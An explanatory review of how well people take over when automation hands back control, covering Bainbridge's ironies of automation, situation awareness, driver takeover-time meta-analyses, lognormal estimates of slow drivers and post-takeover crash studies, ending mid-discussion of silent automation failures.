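# How well people perform when automation hands back control

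## What is a handback, and what does it ask of a person?

A handback is the moment when an automated system stops controlling something and a person must take over, with or without notice. Pilots face one when the autopilot disconnects, and plant operators face one when the automatic controls meet conditions their designers did not plan for. More recently, drivers have faced them too. For example, a car may be driving itself along a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour while the person behind the wheel reads the news on a phone. Roadworks close the lane ahead, which the car cannot handle. A chime sounds, a light flashes on the dashboard, and the person has seven seconds to take over the driving.

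The person with the phone is a human fallback, someone who must step in when needed to keep an automated system safe. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) worried about human fallbacks long before cars could steer themselves, partly because the job is odd. The person does very little nearly all of the time, then for a few seconds or minutes has to do something difficult straight away.

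The common terms for driving automation in cars come from SAE International, an engineering society that grades it from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A driver is therefore allowed to read in a Level 3 car but not in a Level 2 car, where they are expected to notice roadworks ahead and might not hear a warning chime.

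A takeover request is a signal, such as a chime, that the driver of an automated vehicle must resume control. The time budget, which might be seven seconds, runs from the request or the first sign of the hazard to the point where the system reaches its limit or a collision occurs. Takeover time runs from the request or critical event to the person's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. A driver can intervene quickly but unsafely, for example by grabbing the wheel within a second and swerving into a lorry, so researchers also look at takeover quality, which is how safely and smoothly the person controls the system after intervening.

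### Four kinds of handback

Handbacks differ most in how much the person knows beforehand. In a planned handback, the person knows when it will come and often chooses the moment. For example, a pilot who plans to land by hand disconnects the autopilot during the approach, having already thought through the landing. A requested handback also comes with notice, but the system's limits determine the timing. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites a driving experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and took over, on average, 19.8 seconds after it began.

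An abrupt handback with an alert leaves no such margin, because the alert comes at the same moment as the loss of automatic control. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, a warning sounded and the pilots were immediately flying the aircraft themselves. A silent handback has no alert. A Level 2 car that can no longer find the lane markings may stop steering, and a driver who is watching the road learns of it when the car drifts towards the verge.

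A silent handback usually follows a silent failure, in which automation stops working correctly without alerting anyone. The part that fails need not be the part that does the controlling. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed at Detroit in 1987. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off. They relied on a warning system to catch that mistake, but it failed, and only one person on board survived. The time budget starts at the first sign of the hazard, whether or not anyone has seen it, so it can run out before the person knows it has started.

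These kinds differ by degree. Seven seconds is decent notice for a driver who is looking up, but almost none for one who has dozed off.

### The steps of a takeover

Whatever the kind, the person has to get through roughly the same steps. The reader in the car must notice the chime, look up at the road, understand that the lane is closing, choose between braking and changing lane, act on the choice, and then check that the car is doing what it should. Zhang and colleagues describe much the same sequence in the language of psychology, and include a stage that is easy to forget, the moving of hands and feet back to the wheel and pedals. The steps overlap in practice (a hand may be on its way to the wheel before the eyes have found the cones), but each one takes time, and the takeover succeeds only if

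$$T_{\text{needed}} < T_{\text{available}}$$

Here the time available is the time budget. The time needed is longer than the takeover time, because takeover time ends at the first intervention and the car still has to slow down or change lanes after that.

At 100 kilometres an hour the car covers about 28 metres a second, so a seven-second time budget gives the driver about 194 metres before the barrier. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 55 metres. A driver who starts to brake after five seconds stops about half a metre short of the barrier, but one who starts after six seconds, still within the budget, hits it at about 70 kilometres an hour.

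Each step can also fail on its own, and doing the others quickly does not make up for it. Headphones may drown out the chime. The driver may look at the flashing dashboard instead of the road, or look at the road and see cones without realizing that the lane ends. A driver who understands this may still steer into an occupied lane, or choose the correct lane but turn the wheel too far. A driver who brakes, feels the car slow and looks back at the phone has skipped the check.

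Experimenters can time some of these steps much more easily than others. Zhang and colleagues list four usual measures: the times until the driver's gaze moves, the eyes are on the road, the hands are on the wheel, and the driver intervenes. A driver can do all four without understanding the situation.

Which step is hardest depends on the kind of handback. In a planned handback, the person has understood the situation and chosen what to do in advance. In a silent one, the main difficulty is noticing that it has happened. After an abrupt alert, noticing is trivial, but the person has to do everything else in a rush.

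### Bainbridge's argument

The standard account of why people struggle with the later steps comes from *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). The five-page paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

She starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is still left with every task that nobody could work out how to automate. These form an arbitrary collection of jobs, including the hardest, which is taking over when conditions are abnormal.

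Automation then erodes the abilities that those minutes require, most plainly manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Physical skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner when taking over. Such an operator will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction a moment earlier, which makes the checking step unreliable. A handback probably means that something is wrong with the plant, so the operator at that moment ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

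Knowledge of how the plant works also deteriorates, because people build it through use and feedback and retrieve it easily only if they do so often. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

For handbacks, the most important part of Bainbridge's argument may be that operators need to know what the plant is doing right now, because no training course can supply that knowledge. Bainbridge observes that operators of manual plants may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they take over, to get a feel for the process. They keep in mind the results of their own recent predictions and decisions more than raw readings. An operator who must step in quickly for an automatic controller has had no time to build up this knowledge,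 and can act only on minimal information.

Bainbridge thinks the operator cannot make up for this by watching closely. People cannot keep effective watch for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and they watch less well still when the automation has long been reliable (researchers call this automation complacency). When a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and weighs them faster, nobody can check it in real time. Good automation can also hide a developing fault, because a controller that keeps correcting for the fault keeps the readings normal until it can correct no further. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so that the pilot was unaware of the problem until the aircraft fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

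Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own, and some of the studies she cites count against her argument. In one, pilots using an autopilot planned in less depth when the problem was in the environment, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. Her argument identifies several things that automation tends to take from the person, but it doesn't prove that automation makes every takeover worse or establish how much each loss matters. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review built on case studies, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. Such case studies are good evidence that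 the pattern recurs, but weaker evidence of how often it does harm.

### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

Later researchers mostly discuss what Bainbridge described as knowledge of the current state of the process under the name situation awareness, which means a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A person who has stopped following what the automation is doing, and so lacks situation awareness, is out of the loop. Researchers can measure the three parts separately. In one common method, they freeze a simulation at a random moment and ask the participant what was on the screen, what it meant and what was about to happen.

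Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in a 1995 experiment. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. The level of automation ranged from none, where people made every decision themselves, to full, where they watched the program decide. Then the program failed, and participants had to continue without it. After the failure, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, and the slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness.

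People under automation knew the facts in front of them about as well as the others did, but they had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, from working out decisions to following ones made for them. The loss was smaller where people kept some control over the decisions. For the takeover steps, this implies that a person may have looked at the right things all along and still have to start the understanding step from the beginning.

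Choosing routes in a laboratory is very different from flying a plane, and later experiments found more mixed effects. Kaber and Endsley had thirty students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, using ten levels of automation that ranged from fully manual to fully automatic. At random moments the automation stopped and the student had one minute of manual control. While the automation worked, students cleared the most boxes when the computer carried out actions that they had chosen themselves. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber's longer treatment of the same ten levels, reports that people recovered worse from automation failures when they had been removed from carrying out the task. But their awareness was higher when the computer selected among options, so adding automation does not always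 reduce awareness.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a later paper by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, calls the findings on different degrees of automation "somewhat mixed" and the studies few. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with Kaber about this research, also point out that only four of the 18 studies in a well-known pooled analysis included anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Students have no professional skill to lose, so experiments on them can test the loss of current knowledge fairly well but reveal very little about the slow decay of skill that worried Bainbridge.

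### "Ask the human" as the safe option

Many designs treat the person as the safe option and pass control to someone when the system's confidence is low. This moves the risk to the handback. The failure rate of the whole system then depends on how often the machine reaches its limit, multiplied by how often the person fails when it does. These two rates are linked. Endsley, in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), calls the link the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation becomes, the lower the awareness of the people overseeing it and the less likely they are to take over successfully.

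Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system hands back control ten times a year and the person fails once in a hundred handbacks. That makes one accident every ten years. Engineers then improve the machine until it hands back only once a year. If the person, now out of practice, fails once in ten handbacks, there is still one accident every ten years. The two effects need not cancel exactly, and the improvement may well reduce accidents overall. But a designer who counts only the drop in handbacks is assuming that the person fails no more often than before.

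The same question arises when an automated vehicle calls on a remote operator to handle a situation it cannot resolve. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes such an operator as out of the loop from the start, needing precious time to find out what has gone wrong before acting. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog essay, applies Bainbridge's paper to office work in which AI agents do the job while a person monitors them and may step in.

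Much depends on what the system does while the person is catching up. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown will do if the process can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. She wrote that if no reliable automatic response exists and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. An aircraft in flight cannot stop while the pilot works out the problem, and neither can a car at 100 kilometres an hour unless it is designed to pull over by itself.

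## How long do drivers take to resume control?

In most experiments, drivers intervene two to three seconds after a takeover request. The largest meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies), by Zhang and colleagues, covered 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Those studies reported 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers under each set of conditions. The means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from the experiment with the 60-second countdown.

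In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator and reads, plays a game or does nothing while the simulated car drives itself. A broken-down vehicle appears in the lane, a chime sounds, and a computer records when the participant intervenes. Many researchers count it as an intervention when the participant turns the steering wheel two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Others use different thresholds, which makes the studies a little harder to compare. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

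### What makes drivers faster or slower

Studies differ in many ways at once, so the safest comparisons are between two conditions within the same study, where the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged these differences across studies:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget, against a shorter one | +1.35 s | six or more |
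| Holding a device, against not holding one | +1.33 s | six or more |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s | six or more |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s | six or more |
| Takeover request, against none | −0.58 s | six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert | +1.19 s | four or five |
| Request with sound or vibration, against visual only | −1.41 s | four or five |
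| Other traffic, against an empty road | +0.49 s | four or five |

The 1.35-second figure is an average over experiments that compared different pairs of time budgets, so it does not mean that drivers take that much longer for every extra second they get.

Holding a phone delays a driver's takeover by more than a second, while watching something on a fixed screen delays it by about a third of a second. The reason seems to be largely physical, as drivers in one of Zhang's own experiments needed more time to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and process the request. In *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, Hu and colleagues (2024) similarly found across 42 papers that tasks occupying the eyes and mind lengthened takeover time, and that tasks also occupying the hands lengthened it more. Most of the other factors they examined had no significant effect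 across different scenarios.

Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, the overall average includes many practised takeovers and probably understates how long a driver needs for the first one.

These averages do not describe every driver either. In a simulator experiment, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of extra warning time, heavier traffic and inexperience varied from driver to driver (*Identifying factors affecting driver takeover time and crash risk*).

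*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025) covers 51 studies and partly agrees with the 2019 meta-analysis. In both, drivers were faster with a request than without one, and longer time budgets went with longer takeover times. But the 2025 analysis found shorter times in heavier traffic and longer times when the request was urgent, the opposite of the 2019 results. Sekadakis and Yannis suggest that busy roads keep drivers attentive.

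The older result, that drivers take longer to resume control in heavier traffic, has better support. A regression across studies also reflects other differences between them, such as the type of road or the task. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, includes a single experiment in which younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Drivers may need longer in heavy traffic because they have to check for cars in the next lane.

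### Drivers take longer when they have longer

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more warning, even though the extra time doesn't slow their reactions. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the psychologist Heikki Summala drew for ordinary braking, between a driver's ability to intervene quickly and the motivation to do so. A driver with three seconds grabs the wheel, while one with fifteen has the time and good reason to check the mirrors and adjust the seat first.

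Their statistical model predicts that drivers take a mean of 2.15 seconds to resume control when a collision is no more than eight seconds away. With everything else the same, it predicts 3.43 seconds when no collision is in sight or the driver has at least fifteen seconds. Response times do not keep rising as drivers get more time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers given 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds on average.

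Drivers take even longer when they are under no time pressure. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour and asked them to take over on request, but only once they felt safe doing so. The median takeover time was 4.57 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and 6.06 seconds when they were reading a magazine. The slowest takeover took 25.75 seconds. The median in the earlier experiments that Eriksson reviewed, most of them with an obstacle ahead, was 2.47 seconds.

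Motivation may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time, even though simple reactions slow with age. They suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and so take over promptly even when they could wait.

Part of the effect of the time budget on takeover times is probably an artefact, though. With a three-second budget, nobody can record a takeover time of five seconds, because the car would have hit the obstacle by then. Some participants in these experiments never reacted, and the reported means leave them out. Tight budgets therefore remove the slowest drivers from the data, which lowers the mean takeover time.

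A takeover time measured under one time budget is a poor guide to takeover times under another. Experiments with long budgets mostly measure how long drivers choose to take. Those with short budgets come closer to measuring how fast drivers can be, but hurried, dangerous steering may also register as a good result.

Researchers usually recommend giving drivers far more time to take over than the average driver uses. Liang and colleagues tabulate studies that recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, which leave an average of 6 seconds to spare after a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They also warn that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. In practice, Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025).

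### Why the average misleads

If nineteen of twenty drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and the other takes 15, the mean is about 3.1 seconds. That is well within a seven-second time budget, but one driver in twenty does not take over in time.

Takeover times are skewed to the right, because nobody can respond in much less than half a second but there is hardly any limit to how late a person can be. In the 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher.

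The meta-analysis gives an average of 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures the spread of the 520 group means, not the spread between individual drivers. It reflects differences between experiments, such as a tight time budget in one and a 60-second countdown in another, and doesn't show the differences between people within each group. Liang and colleagues mistakenly describe the 520 means as takeover cases, and *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) treats 2.72 seconds as the minimum that a driver needs to regain control safely, although many drivers need longer than the average.

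To estimate how many drivers miss a deadline, one needs the mean and standard deviation of individual drivers under one set of conditions, and an assumption about the shape of the curve. A common choice for reaction times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. If the times have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then their logarithms have variance and mean

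$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the share of drivers who take longer than $t$ seconds is

$$P(T > t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Take a mean of 3.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Then $\sigma$ is 0.472 and $\mu$ is 0.987. The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which lies 2.03 standard deviations above $\mu$, so about 2.1% of drivers take longer than seven seconds. That is one driver in 47, from a group whose average is less than half the budget. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.4% of drivers beyond seven seconds.

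The same calculation works on real experiments. Two of the groups below come from studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate. The third comes from *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), in which 17 Volvo employees played a tablet game in a real car on a test track while a hidden driver in the back seat simulated the automation.

| Drivers | Mean | Standard deviation | Estimated share beyond 7 s | Estimated share beyond 10 s |
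|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 3.00 s | 1.50 s | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Younger drivers on the phone, heavy traffic | 3.66 s | 1.24 s | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Test-track drivers after 14 minutes of automation | 3.53 s | 1.18 s | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| Older drivers who had been reading, no urgency | 4.33 s | 1.84 s | 8.3% | 1.2% |

The invented group is the fastest on average, but its times are more spread out, so it has more drivers who need over seven seconds than two of the slower groups do.

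In practice the mean and the spread tend to rise together. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between them across 397 conditions, so whatever slows the average driver usually slows the slowest drivers even more. Suppose holding a phone raises the mean in the invented example from 3.0 to 4.3 seconds. If the standard deviation stayed at 1.5 seconds, about 5% of drivers would take longer than seven seconds. If it grew in proportion to the mean, about 10% would, which is five times the original share.

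These percentages are rough and could be wrong in either direction. The older readers in the last row were in no hurry, and some of those who took eight seconds would surely have been quicker if they'd had only seven. On the other hand, experiments that drop people who never responded leave out the very drivers the calculation is meant to count. And a sample of 17 people contains almost no information about what happens to one driver in a thousand, so any estimate at that level comes from the assumed curve, not the data.

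The test-track experiment provides a small check on the lognormal curves. Each of the 17 drivers received two requests, one after 4.5 minutes of automation and another after 14 minutes, and had six seconds to switch off the automation each time. The curves predict 0.6 misses in these 34 requests, and there was one. That is encouraging, but one miss in 34 is compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.1% and 15%.

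Some drivers never respond to the request to take over, so a curve of takeover times does not describe them. If one driver in 200 sleeps through the request, at least 0.5% of takeovers fail, however quickly the others respond. Zhang and colleagues similarly write that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and that their analysis cannot establish what time budget is safe.

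### What simulators leave out

Sleepiness is one of the main gaps. Zhang and colleagues could not include it in their analysis because few papers recorded how drowsy the drivers were. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) asked 24 volunteers to sleep no more than four hours the night before, then had them nap for up to an hour while a simulated car drove itself. A request woke them and gave them 30 seconds to take over by pressing a button. Drivers woken from the lightest stage of sleep were clearly slower than those who were already awake, while the delay after deeper sleep was not statistically significant. But drivers made more errors after waking from deeper sleep. People can evidently press a button before they are fit to drive, and takeover time does not measure this.

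Experiments are also short, whereas an owner might use an automated car for months before it asks for help on a dull motorway. In Eriksson's simulator, a new request to switch control came every 30 to 45 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues compared 4.5 minutes of automation with 14, and the mean time rose from 2.91 to 3.53 seconds. Much of that increase came from four drivers who let go of the buttons too soon and had to press them again. Without them, the mean after 14 minutes was 3.12 seconds. An earlier simulator study that they cite found a difference of about half a second between ten minutes and an hour. These effects are modest, but we can infer little from them about what happens after fifty quiet journeys.

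The lack of real danger in a simulator probably slows responses, because participants may feel less need to hurry. But Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants know they are in an experiment. They may therefore expect something to happen and respond sooner. It is hard to say from first principles which effect is larger.

Road experiments suggest that simulators somewhat overstate takeover times. Eriksson repeated the unhurried experiment with 12 drivers in a Tesla on two English motorways, using the same spoken request. According to *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator*, drivers were about 30% faster on the road than in the simulator. The comparison is imperfect because the road drivers were not the people tested in the simulator, had extra driver training, and had a safety driver beside them.

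Professional test drivers are even faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Eriksson cites a Google figure of 0.84 seconds from 272 events. These drivers were supervising prototypes as their job, so their times are better evidence of how quickly an attentive professional can take over than of how quickly someone using a phone will.

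The gap between simulator and road results narrows when ordinary drivers are given a distracting task. The two test-track conditions together averaged 3.22 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues note that the 2019 meta-analysis, based almost entirely on simulators, predicts about 3.20 seconds for a ten-second time budget, while another review predicts 3.75 seconds.

The closest match to a Level 3 car in ordinary use is the public-road study by Pipkorn, Tivesten and Flannagan, *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*. Thirty people each received four requests, after five or six minutes of automated driving during which they could do as they liked. All of them switched off the automation within 10 seconds. Their response depended more on where they were looking when the request came than on how many requests they had already had. For 38% of requests, they were already looking at the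 road. These results support giving drivers ten seconds to take over, but 120 requests are too few to settle the matter. Even if 2% of takeovers failed in general, there would be about a one in eleven chance of seeing no failures in a study of this size.

Takeover time is much harder to measure in the Level 2 cars that people already own, because drivers often take over without any request, which leaves no signal to start timing from. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in everyday traffic. They closely reviewed those that happened while the driver was keeping lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the reviewed takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the system disengaged. The records also contain only takeovers that happened, so drivers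 who failed to notice a hazard are missing from the data rather than counted as very slow.

Level 2 drivers also cannot count on a useful warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars warned the driver only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. Even the fastest of the 520 groups in the meta-analysis took an average of 0.69 seconds to resume control.

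A driver who responds in time may still need much longer to regain awareness of the traffic. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza recorded where drivers looked on public roads. After the take-over request, drivers first looked away from the road ahead, and at least 15 seconds passed before they watched it as much as they did in normal manual driving.

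## How well do drivers perform once they have taken over?

The share of drivers who crash after taking over ranges from none in some simulator experiments to more than half in others. Takeover time explains little of this difference. Groups of drivers who intervene equally quickly can have very different collision rates, because drivers still have to choose a manoeuvre and carry it out after grabbing the wheel, often with an incomplete picture of the traffic.

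### How researchers measure takeover quality

A collision is the plainest sign of a bad takeover, but it is a crude measure. A driver who misses a parked van by a hand's width counts as a success. And if one driver in a hundred crashes, an experiment with 30 people will probably record no crashes at all. Researchers therefore also measure how close the driver came to a collision and how roughly the car moved. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 cars and counted the measures that each one used. These are some of the common ones, along with mirror checks, which are rarer:

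| Measure | What it records | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of lane position | How much the car wanders from side to side | 19 |
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to hitting something | 17 |
| Spread of steering angle | How much the driver moves the wheel | 11 |
| Steering reversals | How often the driver turns one way and then back | 8 |
| Maximum steering angle | The sharpest turn of the wheel | 8 |
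| Peak acceleration or braking | The most abrupt change of speed | 7 |
| Number of collisions | Crashes during the takeover | 7 |
| Time to first side-mirror glance | How soon the driver checks the next lane | 3 |

Time to collision is the number of seconds before the car would hit the obstacle if both kept their current speeds. Researchers usually take the lowest value between the takeover request and the end of the manoeuvre, and treat a higher minimum as a sign of a safer takeover.

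Scoring a takeover by how far the driver stays from the obstacle can mislead. A driver who brakes hard as soon as the chime sounds, without looking behind, could score better than one who checks the mirror, waits for a gap and changes lane smoothly, but may have forced the lorry behind to swerve. Liang and colleagues' review reports a related objection, that drivers often achieve a long minimum time to collision by braking abruptly. Some researchers avoid relying on any single number by having trained observers score a video of the whole takeover, although the score then depends on the observers' judgement.

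Even studies that share a measure often compute it differently. Cao and colleagues found ten definitions of the moment when takeover time ends. One team waited until the driver had turned the steering wheel 10 degrees, and another only 0.25 degrees. If a driver turns the wheel at a steady 10 degrees a second, these thresholds give takeover times almost a second apart, which is as large as many of the effects researchers are trying to detect. The term "reaction time" also varied, meaning the time until the driver began a manoeuvre in one paper and the time until the driver's hands returned to the wheel in another.

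Meta-analyses can pool hundreds of takeover times but have much less to pool on takeover quality, because studies measure it differently, and one study's lane position can't be averaged with another's peak braking. Collisions mean roughly the same thing in every study, but few papers report them.

### Two early experiments

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave inattentive drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds to take over at 120 kilometres an hour, and compared their performance with ordinary manual driving. Drivers with five seconds intervened after 2.10 seconds on average, and those with seven after 2.89. Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less time decide and react faster, but that their reactions are "generally worse in quality".

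Some arithmetic shows how a quicker response can leave a driver worse off. The average driver with the five-second budget had 2.90 seconds left on intervening, while the average driver with seven seconds had 4.11. A car travelling at speed $v$ that is $t$ seconds from a stationary obstacle can stop just in time if it brakes steadily at

$$a = \frac{v}{2t}$$

At 120 kilometres an hour, $v$ is 33.3 metres per second, so the car has to brake at 5.7 metres per second squared in the shorter condition and 4.1 in the longer one. Drivers in the shorter condition responded 0.8 seconds sooner but had to brake about 40% harder, or steer round the obstacle with less time to check the next lane.

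Seven seconds has since become a common time budget in experiments, although Liang and colleagues note in their review that Gold's drivers still had low situation awareness with that much time.

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) studied how long drivers need to settle after a handback. In the simulator, the automation switched off either at regular intervals or once the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. The paper's summary gives about 15 seconds for drivers to resume control. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, reports from the same work that drivers at 70 miles an hour needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably, by which time the car has covered more than a kilometre. The two figures probably describe different stages of recovery.

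Unstable steering isn't necessarily dangerous, since a car can wander a little and stay in its lane. But a measurement that stops when the driver finishes changing lanes, a few seconds after the request, would miss most of this period. The 15-second figure also fits the public-road study by Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, in which drivers' attention to the road took at least that long to recover.

### How often drivers crash after taking over

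*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies, only eight of which reported collision rates. Nobody crashed in four of these, while rates in the others reached 60% in some conditions. The mean collision rate across the 22 sets of conditions with a usable figure was 7.6%.

That average says very little about the chance of a crash on a real road. Researchers choose the obstacle, the traffic and the time budget, so they largely decide how many of their drivers will crash. The comparisons within studies are more useful, because they show what makes crashes more likely:

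- **Short time budgets.** One experiment tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found that the probability of a crash settled near zero above 10 seconds.
- **Demanding tasks.** In three experiments, drivers crashed more often when the task they had been doing was harder. They also took longer to intervene.
- **Looking away.** Another team sorted drivers by how much they looked at the road during automation. The high-risk group crashed in 45.0% of cases and the low-risk group in 15.2%.

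Soares and colleagues also grouped conditions with similar designs. Two groups had almost the same mean takeover time, about 2.6 seconds, but their mean collision rates were 15.4% and 1.7%. Drivers in the group with the higher rate more often had to do another task while the car drove. The comparison uses only 18 collision rates, and the groups differed in other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of the task. But it shows that crash rates can be high even when takeover times are normal.

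In *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025), drivers read a moving text for about six minutes while a simulated car followed another vehicle at 110 kilometres an hour. The vehicle ahead then changed lane and revealed a stationary car, and a request gave the driver eight seconds to take over. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane. The text stopped two seconds before the request, and the nearer car entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after it, so drivers had five seconds to notice that car and judge its speed.

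Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 crashed, mostly into the nearer of the two fast cars. All 50 had taken over before they crashed, because Schnebelen and colleagues had excluded anyone who never responded. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and changed lane after both cars had passed, and the other 22 merged between the cars.

A crash rate of 44% is high for a time budget of eight seconds, which is longer than the usual seven, but the scene was designed to be hard. Schnebelen and colleagues adapted it from an earlier experiment, in which 59% of participants crashed, because it split drivers into similar numbers who crashed and who didn't. Each person also faced only one critical takeover, and earlier research shows that people crash less once they have practised. The result is good evidence that eight seconds can be too few when the driver must understand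 a complicated scene, but it doesn't show how often drivers will meet such a scene.

### Why some drivers succeed

Because everyone faced the same emergency, Schnebelen and colleagues could compare the drivers who crashed with those who did not. Participants also took nine tests of attention, coordination and thinking, and the researchers looked for the combination of test scores and driving experience that best predicted who would avoid a collision.

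The strongest predictor of avoiding a collision was spatial working memory, the ability to hold a few positions in mind. In the test, people repeat a growing sequence of squares that light up on a grid. A score two squares higher went with 56% better odds of avoiding a collision. For an average participant, that means a chance of about 66% instead of 56%. People who could follow a moving ball more accurately with a mouse also did better, as did those who drove more kilometres a year. Age and years since passing the driving test did not help predict the outcome.

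People who were better at ignoring distractions and at stopping an action they had begun were more likely to crash. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers concentrated so well on the text that they were slow to shift their attention from it, or that they kept treating the mirrors as a distraction. This is plausible, but they did not track where the drivers looked. An earlier experiment they discuss found no link between this kind of self-control and takeover performance, but it did find that working memory helped drivers who had no other task.

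The model correctly classified 80 of the 113 drivers (71%), while guessing that everyone would succeed would have been right for 56%. It identified 50 of the 63 successes but only 30 of the 50 crashes. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers chose the five predictors from more than 32,000 combinations using the same 113 people. When they compared the two groups one test at a time, no difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Working memory probably matters in this kind of scene, but these tests are not accurate enough to show who can safely serve as a human fallback.

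### When the automation fails silently

In most of these experiments, drivers got a signal that the automation was stopping. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) gave no signal in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds watched a simulated car steer itself round a bend at about 18 miles an hour. In every 15-second trial the steering went slightly or badly wrong, and the participant had to notice and take over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

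Mole and colleagues graded 28 kinds of failure by how long the car would take to leave its lane if nobody acted, from about two seconds to almost twenty. Call this time $F$. On average, participants took over with a safety margin of

$$M = 0.33 + 0.36F$$

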